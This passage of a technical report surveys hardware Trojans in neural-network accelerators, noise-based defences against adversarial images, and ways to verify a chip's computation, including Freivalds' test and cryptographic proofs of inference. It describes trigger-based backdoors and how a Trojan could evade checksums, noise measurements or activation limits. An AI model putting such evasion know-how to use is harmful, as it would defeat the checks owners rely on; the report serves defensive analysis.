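where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. With σ_w = 0.1, the error is typically 0.2 for activations of size 2 and 1.0 for activations of size 10. Output noise of 0.5 stays at 0.5 in both cases. An attacker might therefore find a picture that produces smaller activations and so less weight noise, but could not reduce the output noise in this way.

The experiment doesn't confirm this explanation. The paper concludes that whether the noise depends on the input matters, and that where the noise is added hardly does. However, all of the simulated weight noise depended on the input and none of the output noise did, so the results can't separate the effect of input dependence from the effect of location.

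The researchers then gave the attacker access to the physical chip. For PGD, the attacker sent 2,000 random inputs through each block of memory and looked for the weights that best explained the measured outputs:

Ĝ = argmin_G Σ_b ‖G x_b − ỹ_b‖

Here x_b is the b-th input and ỹ_b is the chip's noisy output. The attacker calculated gradients from the estimated weights Ĝ, except for OnePixel, which needed only the chip's logits. On a sample of 1,000 test images, these attacks worked better than those calculated on the simulated chip, probably because the simulation contains typical programming errors, while an attacker with the chip can measure its actual errors. Each block has 256 inputs, so 2,000 measurements also average out much of the fluctuation.

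Even these attacks succeeded less often than attacks on the digital accelerator. They also require detailed knowledge of the hardware, and the pictures they produce are tailored to a single chip. However, in earlier simulations for *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) found that attackers who took the analog hardware into account could get around the protection. Lammie and colleagues expect the protection to weaken as manufacturers build more precise analog chips.

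### Random precision, approximate multipliers and low voltage

Digital chips normally compute the same result every time, so a defender has to introduce errors on purpose. Several groups proposed ways to do this in 2020 and 2021.

*2-in-1 Accelerator* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes a chip that switches at random among precisions from 4 to 16 bits. A network quantized to 5 bits rounds its values differently from the same network at 11 bits, so an adversarial change calculated for one often fails on the other. The switching is essential, because a fixed low precision made the network easier to fool when the attacker used that precision too. The researchers also trained the network on adversarial examples at randomly chosen precisions.

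On CIFAR-10, switching raised a small network's accuracy under a PGD attack from 51.17% to 65.15%. Its accuracy on clean images hardly changed, at 82.02% without switching and 82.16% with it. A larger network gained about 12 percentage points under attack but lost nearly 4 on clean images.

In *Defensive Approximation*, Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues (2020) replaced exact multipliers with simpler, inexact ones. Each small adder in an exact multiplier adds two bits, A and B, and a carry, C. The replacement ignores the carry and outputs 2A + B, which is right for four of the eight possible inputs and off by one for the rest. The researchers used it only for the fraction part of floating-point numbers, because errors in the exponent could ruin the network.

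Attacks that always fooled the exact networks succeeded only 1% to 28% of the time on an approximate digit-recognition network and 12% to 38% on an approximate CIFAR-10 network. Clean accuracy fell from 97.93% to 97.67% for digit recognition and from 81% to 80% for CIFAR-10. The paper's text gives the drop for digit recognition as 0.01%, but its results table shows 0.26 points.

The same two numbers always produce the same wrong product, so an attacker who has the chip can include these errors in the calculation. Guesmi and colleagues tested this case and found that the attacker had to alter the picture more strongly. But imitating the multiplier in software was so slow that producing one adversarial picture took five to six days, so they tried only two attacks on a few pictures. An attacker with the real chip could run the network at full speed. *Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial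 Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers* (2024) later extended such tests to newer multipliers and ResNet-50, in what it calls a feasible time.

Lowering a chip's supply voltage also causes errors, because signals travel more slowly and some arrive too late. The locations of these errors vary from chip to chip but stay the same on any one chip. *Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues, 2021) proposed two defenses that use these errors. The first runs the network only at low voltage, which restored the correct answer for 50% to 55% of adversarial images and saved about 30% of the energy. The second runs each image at both normal and low voltage and treats different answers as a sign of an attack. It detected an average of 77% of adversarial images for a CIFAR-10 network and 90% for an ImageNet network, but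 used about 70% more energy.

In a representative ImageNet test, the method made errors on about 10% of clean pictures. If it flagged all of these as attacks, and one picture in 1,000 was adversarial, the owner would get about 110 false alarms for every attack detected. The network also needed fine-tuning to the chip's errors, because without it accuracy fell to almost zero at the highest error rates.

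The evidence comes mostly from simulated errors. When the researchers lowered the voltage of a physical FPGA far enough, the processor that shared its power supply kept crashing, so they injected errors into the multipliers instead and reproduced them in software.

### Hidden gradients and averaging attacks

The main objection to all these defences is that they may only hide the gradients an attacker follows, leaving the network as easy to fool as before. In its common form, PGD changes each pixel by a small step α:

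x ← x + α · sign(∂L/∂x)

Each step of the attack follows only the sign of the gradient, and the attack then trims the total change to stay within the limit ε. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 0.2, and the chip adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single run then gives the right sign 58% of the time, only slightly better than chance. *Robustness Hidden in Plain Sight* describes this effect in analog chips, whose errors interfere with calculating the exact gradient.

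An attacker can get around this by running the same picture n times and averaging the gradients. If the noise is independent in each run and has standard deviation σ, the average has a standard deviation of

σ / √n

With 100 runs, the noise falls from 1 to 0.1, and the attacker gets the right sign 98% of the time. Researchers call this approach expectation over transformation, because the attacker looks for the change that does the most damage on average over the noise:

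max_{‖δx‖ ≤ ε} mean_noise L(x + δx, noise; y)

An attack with 100 steps now needs 10,000 runs instead of 100. On a chip that processes 1,000 pictures a second, those runs take ten seconds, plus the time to calculate the gradients.

Averaging doesn't remove fixed errors, such as those from inaccurate programming or the weak spots of a low-voltage chip, but an attacker with access to the chip can measure them and treat them as part of the network. They therefore protect mainly against attackers who have never had access to that particular chip. Lammie and colleagues found that fixed and changing noise protected equally well, but this may not hold against an attacker who measures the fixed noise or averages out the changing noise.

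Fu and colleagues tested an averaging attack on their small CIFAR-10 network. The attack calculated each change to the input from the network's average output over all the precisions the chip could choose.

| Attack | Accuracy without switching | Accuracy with switching | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.17% | 65.15% | 13.98 |
| PGD, 20 steps, averaged over all precisions | 51.17% | 60.14% | 8.97 |
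| AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks | 47.18% | 54.56% | 7.38 |
| Bandits, which uses no gradients from the network | 59.75% | 71.75% | 12.00 |

Averaging eliminated about a third of the gain from switching. AutoAttack reduced accuracy even further, even though Fu and colleagues did not adapt it to the switching, so the averaging attack was not the worst case. A stronger test would combine the two attacks.

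Lammie and colleagues answer the objection that the hardware only hides gradients by testing Square and OnePixel, two attacks that don't use gradients. The analog chip resisted these too. Fu and colleagues make the same argument with the Bandits attack. These results are good evidence that hidden gradients are not the whole explanation, but they don't show that a network is robust to an attacker who averages over the noise.

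Attacks that don't use gradients still have to compare the network's outputs before and after a change to the input, and noise can make that comparison wrong. If a change helps the attacker by 0.1 and the noise in each output has a standard deviation of 0.5, a single comparison is right only 56% of the time. Averaging 100 runs of each input raises this to 92%. Lammie and colleagues don't describe averaging repeated runs for the Square or OnePixel attacks.

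Noise can still offer some protection when the attacker averages over many runs, because the finished picture has to fool the chip in a new run with new noise. Suppose the attacker gives the wrong class an average lead of 1 over the correct one, and the noise in this lead is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The attack then succeeds 84% of the time. With an average lead of 2, it succeeds 98% of the time. The same noise makes the chip misclassify a clean picture 16% of the time if the correct class has an average lead of only 1.

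Noise should therefore work best against attacks that only just succeed. *DNNShield* (2022) supports this. In tests on VGG16 and ResNet-50, it found that earlier approximation defences with fixed error rates could not reliably detect adversarial images that the network misclassified with high confidence.

### If the foundry controls the noise

These experiments all assumed an honest manufacturer. Lee and colleagues point out that a hardware Trojan breaks the usual assumption that a chip follows its design, and the noise is part of that design. The discussion here of what a hostile foundry could do to the noise is based on analysis rather than measurements.

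The foundry could learn the noise that the defence relies on. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer measure each chip's errors by gradually lowering the voltage and running a self-test. A dishonest manufacturer could then pass the actual chip's error profile to an outsider. In their tests, the defence detected 81% to 100% of adversarial images from attackers who knew about it, but those attackers were given a different simulated chip. With an analog chip, the foundry could also add a circuit that leaks the internal signals needed to estimate the weights.

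Random precision depends on a random number generator, which the foundry could also sabotage. Becker and colleagues' altered generator had only 32 truly random bits but still passed standard statistical tests. A choice among 13 precisions reveals at most 3.7 bits, so nine or ten observed choices might be enough to work out the sequence. Lower precisions run faster, so an attacker could perhaps identify these choices by timing the chip. The attacker could then prepare an adversarial image for the next precision.

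The foundry could also weaken the defence by making the chip less noisy. The owner would probably welcome the change, because IBM's network was about 3.5 percentage points more accurate without the analog noise. An honest foundry that improved its analog process would weaken the defence in the same way. A precision switch stuck at 4 bits would also be hard to notice. Fu and colleagues measured clean accuracy between 81.5% and 84.7% across several settings of their larger network, including a fixed 4 bits. The fixed 4-bit setting also used the least energy.

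A more selective Trojan could turn off the noise only when a trigger pattern appears. It would not need to store a wrong answer, because accurate computation on the outsider's altered picture would produce one. Comparing the chip's logits with those calculated in software would reveal nothing suspicious, since the two sets would match more closely than usual.

An owner can measure the noise by running the same picture through the chip many times. A thousand runs would give the noise's standard deviation to within about 2%, if the noise is roughly normal and independent between runs. This would reveal a permanent reduction in noise if the owner knew how noisy the chip should be, but it would miss one that occurs only when triggered.

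It would be safer to take the randomness from a source that the foundry doesn't control. For example, a separate chip could choose the precision. The owner could check that the accelerator used that precision by repeating some of the calculations at the same precision on another computer. Analog noise is harder to check because there is no single correct output.

Even trustworthy noise offers little protection against a Trojan that overwrites the logits. Noise might disrupt a trigger that requires exact activation values, such as one set off by Clements and Lao's chosen picture. It probably wouldn't disrupt the trigger in *HAMLOCK*, because the neurons that activate it can exceed their thresholds by a wide margin.

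## Checking the computation while the chip runs

An owner who can't make a network withstand a malicious chip can still check the chip's results as they arrive. The suspect chip can't check itself, so the owner needs a trusted checker, which is a separate processor from a source the owner has good reason to trust. The checker can be small and old, since older chips were easier to inspect in Puschner and colleagues' imaging trial. But old chips are slow, so a check is most useful if it takes much less work than running the network.

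### Hashes and signed statements

A hash function turns data of any length into a short number that almost certainly changes if the data change. The owner calculates the hash of the correct weights before deployment and compares it with new hashes of the stored weights during use. *AccHashtag* does this to detect attacks that flip bits in DRAM. It hashes only the layers most sensitive to errors, using a dedicated FPGA circuit that runs in parallel with the network. This works against an attacker who targets the most damaging bits, but it would miss random errors that badly made memory causes in the other layers.

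A hash of the memory also cannot detect changes to the weights after they leave memory. The Trojan that Warnecke and colleagues built replaces weights as they enter the accelerator, so the hash stays correct. A circuit that hashes the weights at the multipliers would detect the replacement, but it would be inside the suspect chip, and a dishonest manufacturer could make it always output the expected hash.

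Attestation is a statement of what a chip is running, signed by the chip with a secret key that never leaves the hardware. *Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Systems via Hardware/Software Co-design* presents a related system, DeepAttest, which lets a device run only models that carry that device's fingerprint. DeepAttest relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from other software. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that evidence of this kind depends on trusting the hardware.

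A supplier that makes both the accelerator and its signing circuit can make the circuit sign anything. Even a signing circuit that works correctly reports only what it measures, typically the firmware and the loaded model. Warnecke and colleagues' attack alters neither, so the signed statement would be accurate but would not reveal the attack.

### Testing a matrix product

A checksum tests the results instead of the weights. If a layer computes y = Wx, its outputs must satisfy

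Σᵢ yᵢ = Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ, with cⱼ = Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ

The owner calculates the column sums cⱼ once and then checks the whole layer with a single weighted sum. One wrong output changes the total, but two opposite errors cancel out.

In *SecONN*, Nishida, Midoh and colleagues (2024) use a simple checksum to protect an optical accelerator against an attacker who heats one spot on the chip. In their simulation of a digit-recognition network, a single fault lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 93.8% on average at a random spot, and to 2.5% at the worst spot. They train the network so that the first half of its outputs balances the second half, and an ordinary coprocessor raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. This check misses faults that shift both halves equally, so the chip also runs the calculation with light of other wavelengths, which changes the effective weights and tends to upset the balance.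 In simulation, the method detected an average of 88.7% of the wrong answers caused by the attack.

A Trojan designer who knows the rule can avoid setting off the alarm. For example, if classes 0 to 4 form the first half, the Trojan can add 4 to the output for class 3 and subtract 4 from the output for class 1, which leaves the balance unchanged.

Freivalds' test prevents this by using random numbers that the attacker can't predict. Suppose the accelerator returns C as the product of the matrices A and B. The checker picks a random column of numbers, r, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is correct, the two always match.

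With a semicolon separating the rows, take

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], AB = [19 22; 43 50]

and suppose a Trojan returns C = [20 21; 43 50]. The first row still adds up to 41, so a checksum that only adds each row finds nothing. With r = (2, 1), the checker gets

Br = (16, 22)

A(Br) = (60, 136)

Cr = (61, 136)

The first entries differ, which also shows that the error is in the first row.

*Secure Private and Adaptive Matrix Multiplication Beyond the Singleton Bound* (2021) says the test takes three multiplications of a matrix by a column. For n × n matrices, that is 3n² multiplications of numbers, while recomputing the product the ordinary way takes n³. With n = 4,096, the test needs about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion, roughly 1,400 times fewer.

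To find the chance of missing an error, let E = C − AB. The test misses the error only if Er = 0. Suppose some row of E has a nonzero entry in position j. Whatever the other entries of r are, at most one value of rⱼ makes that row's sum zero. If the checker picks each entry from q equally likely values and repeats the test s times, then

P(miss) ≤ (1/q)ˢ

If the entries are 0 or 1, one test misses an error at most half the time, and 20 tests all miss it at most about once in a million times. If each entry can take 2³¹ possible values, a single test misses an error at most once in two billion times.

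A checker can keep its numbers small by calculating modulo a prime p, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. The checker would then miss an error of exactly p, so it must also reject outputs that are too large to be correct.

The accelerator must not have access to r in advance. In the example, a Trojan with access to r = (2, 1) could add 1 to the first entry of a row and subtract 2 from the second without changing the test result. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) therefore fixes the claimed C before drawing the random numbers. The random numbers should come from the checker's own generator, not the accelerator's.

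### Single inputs and the steps between layers

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in a picture, so one picture produces a matrix product to test. For one picture, a fully connected layer, such as the last layer of most image classifiers, multiplies its weights by only one column of activations. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) points out that Freivalds' test then saves nothing, because combining the random numbers with the weights takes as much work as computing the layer.

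*Slalom* (2018) avoids this by using the fact that the weights don't change. The trusted processor picks a secret row of random numbers, s, and calculates u = sW once. For each new input x and claimed output y, it only has to compare

u · x with s · y

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this check takes 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. Reusing s for N checks makes a miss at most N times as likely. If one check misses at most one error in two billion, the chance of any miss in a million checks is at most about 0.05%.

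Merbaum and colleagues' method needs no stored secret. Checking a few randomly chosen outputs would take little computation, but it would usually miss a single wrong one. The method therefore uses an error-correcting code, which turns the outputs into a longer list in which even one wrong output changes many entries. If every error changed at least 10% of the list, checking 200 random entries would miss it less than once in a billion tries. Anyone can prepare the encoded weights in advance, because the code and the weights are public.

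With this method, a laptop without a separate graphics processor used an untrusted server to run Llama 4, a model with 400 billion parameters. The laptop checked the server's work and received 7 to 15 tokens a second over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. It ran the steps between the matrix products itself, including normalization, attention and the activation functions.

Freivalds' test covers only the multiplications, so the checker also has to run or check the steps between them, such as the activation functions. Otherwise, a Trojan in the accelerator could alter the activations after the test of one layer and before the test of the next. The checker therefore needs access to all the activations. Clements and Lao's digit-recognition network produces about 80,000 per picture, or 2.4 megabytes a second at 30 pictures a second and one byte per activation. That is easy to transfer if the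 accelerator can output the activations, but a design with separate hardware for each layer may pass them straight to the next layer and would have to be changed to output them.

### What a rounding tolerance lets through

If the network uses integers, the test can be exact, and a correct chip never causes an alarm. Floating-point results are less predictable. Solberg notes that they depend on the software routine, on how many inputs the chip processes together and on the order of the additions. The checker has to accept a small difference τ:

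|s · y − u · x| ≤ τ

If every entry of s is 1 or −1, a change of less than τ to a single output always passes, however many times the checker repeats the test. For a change δ spread over many outputs, the typical difference is about ‖δ‖, the total size of the change.

Whether a disturbance changes the answer depends on the margin between the two largest logits. In the earlier example with 1,000 neurons and a margin of 4, an attacker needed a disturbance of size 8. With τ = 1, a disturbance of that size spread over all the neurons passes one test about 10% of the time, and passes all ten tests with fresh random numbers about once in ten billion tries. If the margin were 0.2, a disturbance of size 0.4 would be enough, and it would pass one test about 99% of the time.

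Training for larger margins and testing with a tolerance could therefore complement each other. The checker could accept answers with a large margin and send close calls to a slower, exact check. This combination is based on analysis and has not been tested. The backdoors of Möller and colleagues need only the rounding differences between honest processors, so looking for errors would not catch them, but the checker would send their near-ties to the exact check.

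### Activation limits and the last layer

The checker can detect very large errors without redoing any calculation. The owner runs clean pictures through an honest copy of the network, records the range of each activation, and has the checker reject values outside it. This would catch an activation of 10³⁸ caused by a flipped exponent bit, but an attacker can design a Trojan that keeps activations within the range.

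Tight limits also cause false alarms. Suppose the owner sets the limit for each of 10,000 neurons to its highest value over 10,000 clean pictures. A new clean picture has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding any given limit. If the neurons varied independently, about 63% of new clean pictures would exceed at least one limit. Doubling the limits would probably remove most of these alarms, but would also let an attacker change the neurons' values more without setting off an alarm.

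Limits on the logits would often miss the Trojan in *HAMLOCK*, which raises the target's logit by increasing its exponent. If the correct logit is 9 and the target's is 3, doubling the target's logit twice makes it 12, which may be a normal value. Limits on earlier activations might work better, because the one-neuron version relies on a value that ordinary pictures don't reach. The checker could then recognise the attacker's pattern before the logits change. These limits might miss the three-neuron version, since each of its neurons may sometimes reach its threshold on ordinary pictures. These predictions also come from analysis.

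For more protection, the trusted processor can calculate the logits itself. It reads the last hidden activations from the accelerator, multiplies them by its own copy of the final weights and picks the largest result. The final layer of Warnecke and colleagues' traffic-sign network has about 44,000 weights, so even a processor that does only 10 million multiplications a second would need about 4 milliseconds.

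The accelerator's own logits then no longer matter, so the payloads of *HAMLOCK* and of Ahmed and colleagues have no effect. Warnecke and colleagues' published attack also fails, because it changes only the final layer. However, an attacker who expected this defence could move the payload one layer back. Clements and Lao had to alter only about 3 of the 150 neurons in the second-to-last layer of their digit-recognition network to get a chosen answer. The owner would still need Freivalds' test, or another check, for the earlier layers.

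### A second chip from another supplier

An owner can also run the same network on two accelerators from different suppliers and compare the logits. The trusted processor only has to distribute the inputs and compare the results, but the whole computation runs twice. If the chips disagree, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong. Adding a third chip allows a majority vote, but the computation then runs three times.

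Accelerators from two brands may contain the same third-party IP, come from the same foundry or use the same company's memory. A Trojan in the shared part could make both give the same wrong answer, so the owner has to compare their supply chains stage by stage before treating them as independent.

Chips that haven't been tampered with can also produce different results if they round differently, so comparing their results works best for a quantized network with the same rounding rules on both chips.

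### Proofs of a whole computation

A cryptographic proof lets a checker verify a computation without repeating it or trusting the machine that did it. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without listing them. For each answer, the provider's machine produces a proof that the answer follows from the input and the committed weights. A Trojan in that machine can spoil the proof, but unless it breaks the cryptography, it has only a negligible chance of making a proof of a false answer pass.

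Proofs used to be far too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system from that year that needed about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) per token for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388.3 seconds for one run of the same model with zkLLM, a system from 2024. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports proving about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, with proofs that take 1 to 3.7 seconds to check.

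Two systems published in November 2026, FlashProve and Sable, handle much larger models, and each ran on a single graphics processor. The AI company Anthropic and its partners built FlashProve, and Solberg built Sable. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports FlashProve's performance.

| | FlashProve | Sable, 4,096 tokens | Sable, 16,384 tokens |
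|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters |
| Proving speed | about 110 tokens a second | 92.5 seconds in total | 397.5 seconds in total |
| Proving compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 50 times | 41 times |
| Size of the proof | 18.78 MB | 134.8 MiB | 345.7 MiB |
| Checking on one processor core or thread | about 21 seconds | 18.8 seconds | 40.2 seconds |

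The ratios for Sable use Solberg's own software for running the integer model as the baseline. Proving 4,096 tokens takes about 90 times as long as processing them with faster standard software, which is close to FlashProve's figure. Solberg puts the cost of that proof at 6.4 cents.

Nearly all of FlashProve's 110 tokens a second come from the prompt. According to Solberg, each proof by default covers one new token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens, and an optional mode checks a whole reply against a looser standard. FlashProve also accepts truncated replies, so a Trojan that ended replies early could go unnoticed. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that the system covers only an integer version of the model that picks words without randomness.

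Sable proves that whole replies were computed correctly, including the random word choices, but its integer model is less accurate than the original. On a standard text, the two models gave the same next token at 86.3% of positions. Sable's proofs also reveal some information about the weights, so Solberg recommends it for models whose weights are public.

An owner with a trusted machine large enough for the network could rerun the computation there. This takes as much computation as the original run, while a proof takes 50 times as much. Proofs make sense when every trusted machine is too weak to run the network, or when outsiders need to check an answer without having the weights. A car that reads 30 pictures a second could use proofs with this overhead only for a later audit, because the proof would arrive after the car had passed the sign.

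*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a check that requires much less computation. The server commits to all its activations, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only those along a sampled path through the network. Checking them takes 12.44 milliseconds. However, sampling can miss a small change. If a Trojan alters 2 of 5,880 neurons in a layer, as in one of Clements and Lao's attacks, checking one randomly chosen neuron in that layer has a 1 in 2,940 chance of finding the change.

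### Three attacks compared

The table applies each check to the swapped weights of Warnecke and colleagues, the rewritten logits of *HAMLOCK*, and the gradual wear that Heidary and Joardar simulated. The entries are inferred from how the attacks and checks work, not measured. They assume an integer network wherever a check needs exact results.

| Check | Swapped weights | Rewritten logits | Gradual wear | Work for the trusted checker |
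|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of stored weights | misses | misses | misses worn multipliers, finds errors in weight memory | read and hash the weights |
| Attestation | misses | misses | misses | check a signature |
| Freivalds' test on every layer | finds | finds | finds | test each product and run the steps between layers |
| Activation limits | probably misses | may find the one-neuron trigger | finds only large errors | compare activations with stored ranges |
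| Recomputing the last layer | corrects the published attack | corrects | misses errors in earlier layers | run the last layer |
| Second supplier | finds, unless both chips have the Trojan | finds, unless both chips have the Trojan | finds, unless both chips make the same errors | compare two sets of logits |
| Cryptographic proof | finds | finds | finds | verify the proof |

The attacks also differ in how often the computation must be checked to catch them. Warnecke and colleagues' Trojan swaps the weights for every picture, so an exact check would probably reveal it on the first picture after someone arms it.

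Wear also causes errors in ordinary use. Suppose the chip processes 30 pictures a second and wear corrupts one in 1,000. If the owner checks a random 1% of pictures, the checker has a 95% chance of finding an error within three hours. *HAMLOCK*'s Trojan changes the logits only when the pattern is present, so checking 1% of pictures would miss a single attack 99% of the time. The checker therefore has to test every picture that could lead to a dangerous decision.

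The checker also has to test the answer that the car uses. If the accelerator sends one copy to the checker and another to the brakes, a Trojan can alter only the second. The checker should therefore sit between the accelerator and the brakes and pass on the answer it has checked. Merbaum and colleagues' laptop can check after each token or once at the end of the reply. Checking at the end is faster, but by then the user may have acted on an unchecked answer.

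### After an alarm

When an alarm shows that a result is wrong, the car still needs a correct one. The following steps are also this report's analysis. The safest response is to discard the result and recompute it on trusted hardware. After a failed Freivalds' test, recomputing may be quick, because the test shows which rows are wrong. For matrices of size 4,096, recomputing one row takes about 17 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. If many rows are wrong or there is no time to recompute them, the car needs a fallback that works without the neural network, such as slowing down and handing control to the driver.

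An attacker who can no longer make the car misread a stop sign can still exploit this fallback by putting up stickers that set off the alarm and make cars slow down. Lee and colleagues treat this loss of availability as a separate kind of security failure. Recomputing the answer on the trusted processor prevents it, but only if that processor is fast enough.

Running the same image again on the same accelerator is easy, but a correct second result doesn't show that the fault was harmless. Ahmed and colleagues' Trojan can alter every fifth input, so it would not alter an immediate repeat. *HAMLOCK*'s basic Trojan would give the same wrong answer both times.

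The checker should save the image, the activations and the results before anyone resets the chip. The owner can then run the image on other chips of the same type. If several produce the same wrong result, the cause is probably in the design, the masks or the software rather than in one damaged chip. The image may also contain the attacker's pattern, which the owner could use to look for earlier attacks.

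Repairs depend on the cause:

- **Swapped weights:** Reloading the original weights doesn't help, because the accelerator replaces them again. Changing the order in which they reach the accelerator may stop the replacement, as Warnecke and colleagues suggest, until the attacker reprograms the Trojan.
- **Rewritten logits:** The owner can leave the last layer to the trusted processor permanently and keep testing the earlier layers.
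- **Gradual wear:** A slower clock may keep the chip usable for a while. Retraining around the faulty parts may also help if only some of them have failed.

Even if a repair works, the chip may contain other faults. For a dangerous use such as driving, it is safer to replace the chip with one that doesn't share the suspect design, factory or licensed part. The checker should stay in place, because the new chip could have a Trojan too.

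## The case for taking the threat seriously, premise by premise

Checking a chip while it runs costs money, and an owner has reason to pay only if somebody might really have tampered with the chip. The argument that somebody might has four premises:

1. A party with access to the chip's design or manufacture is hostile.
2. Its change can survive testing.
3. The change has a useful effect on the network.
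4. No cheaper route gives the hostile party the same effect.

A single attack requires all four premises to hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each were 70% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be about 24%.

The second premise is strongest for a buyer who has no trustworthy design to compare the chip with and can do little more than hope that a test happens to activate the trigger. The third has good experimental support, because Warnecke and colleagues' Trojan made a network on a physical FPGA misread traffic signs, though nobody appears to have shown this on a chip with fixed wiring. The first and fourth premises are about people and costs, so laboratory experiments provide much less evidence about them.

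### Three public accusations

The best evidence of a hostile supplier would be a Trojan found in a chip on sale. Three well-known accusations are the obvious cases to examine, although none was about a neural network giving wrong answers.

*Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) reported a backdoor in the Actel/Microsemi ProASIC3, a military-grade FPGA. "Backdoor" has its older meaning here, a secret way into a device. According to the slides of a 2012 talk with the same title, the researchers tried the commands that the chip's test port accepted and looked for unused gaps in the programming files. They found a function protected by its own key and extracted the key with a new form of side-channel analysis. An attacker with the key could read the chip's configuration, reprogram the chip or destroy it. The function was part of the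 silicon, so no update could remove it.

After an early draft became public by accident in May 2012, many readers concluded that Chinese manufacturers had put backdoors into American chips. Skorobogatov, in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, says that the researchers never claimed this. The mistake is understandable, because a passage by the researchers, which Schneier (2012) quoted at the time in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, called the chip "manufactured in China" and the backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer".

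Microsemi denied designing any feature to bypass the user's security. In eeNews Europe's *microsemi tackles fpga security worries*, the company said that it disabled the internal test facility in all shipped chips, and that opening it on a programmed chip required the customer's passcode. Errata Security (2012) thought both sides might be right. The researchers had read back the configuration, which Microsemi had said was impossible, but perhaps they had only broken into a higher security level that customers didn't know about. Skorobogatov later wrote that Microsemi had confirmed that the function was the factory's test interface.

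The case therefore established a serious weakness in the silicon, but not that a hostile party was involved. *HAMLOCK* cites "documented silicon backdoors" in military-grade FPGAs to show that its threat model is realistic. If that refers to the ProASIC3, the claim is too strong, because a test interface left in by an honest manufacturer isn't a hardware Trojan.

The second accusation came in October 2018, when Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had planted malicious chips on server motherboards made by Supermicro. According to *Bloomberg story to fuel suspicion of China's hardware* (2018), the story relied on 17 anonymous sources and named Apple and Amazon among 30 affected companies. *Super Micro Says Audit Found No Malicious Motherboard Components, Countering Report* (Fleishman, 2018) describes the alleged chips as able to send data out of the servers. An extra chip on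 a circuit board is much easier to see than an altered circuit inside a processor.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued unusually firm denials of Bloomberg's story. Apple (2018) said it had investigated each of Bloomberg's inquiries and found no evidence. Cluley's *Supermicro says independent investigation found no spy chips on its motherboards* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security and the British intelligence agency GCHQ supported the denials by Apple and Amazon. Business Insider reported that Rob Joyce, a senior US National Security Agency official, had seen no evidence for the story, and that no other reporter had corroborated it. Bloomberg stood by its reporting, according to Fortune's *apple demands bloomberg retract chinese hardware hacking story* (2018).

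Supermicro then hired an outside firm to test a sample of boards, including the type shown in Bloomberg's article and boards bought by companies the article named. Supermicro (2018) told customers that the tests had found no malicious hardware. Supermicro commissioned the tests itself, and a sample can't rule out a few altered boards. But Bloomberg's sources had an easier task, because a single altered board would have been strong evidence for the story, and none appears to have become public.

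The third accusation did concern an AI chip, the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reported that the summons came about two weeks after the US government lifted a ban on selling the H20 to China. The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly called Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely mature. The notice, as translated in heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, doesn't state that the H20 contains this technology. In August, a Chinese state media account went further and alleged that the chip had a hardware backdoor capable of "remote shutdown", according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*.

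NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denied that the company's chips contain any of these and argued that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers. The Chinese newspaper People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs", but it is unclear what would count as proof, since tests can't rule out every hidden function. In the same month, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work. None of these accounts describes technical evidence of a backdoor.

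### What the lack of a confirmed case means

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a hardware Trojan aimed at a neural network outside research. *HAMLOCK* acknowledges the lack of widespread incidents involving accelerators. Reimann and colleagues say that no practical case of any hardware Trojan is conclusively documented. They mention a Syrian radar that failed to warn of an airstrike, purportedly because of a Trojan, but add that such suspicions are hard to confirm.

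How reassuring this silence is depends on how likely the public would have been to learn of a real Trojan. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that such Trojans are in use at 20%. If there was a 90% chance that the public would have learned of them, the silence should lower that estimate to about 2%. If there was only a 10% chance, the estimate should barely move, to about 18%. The lower figure seems closer to the truth, because owners rarely open their chips and would probably blame a strange failure on a defect. The record therefore offers almost no support for the first premise, but only weak evidence against it.

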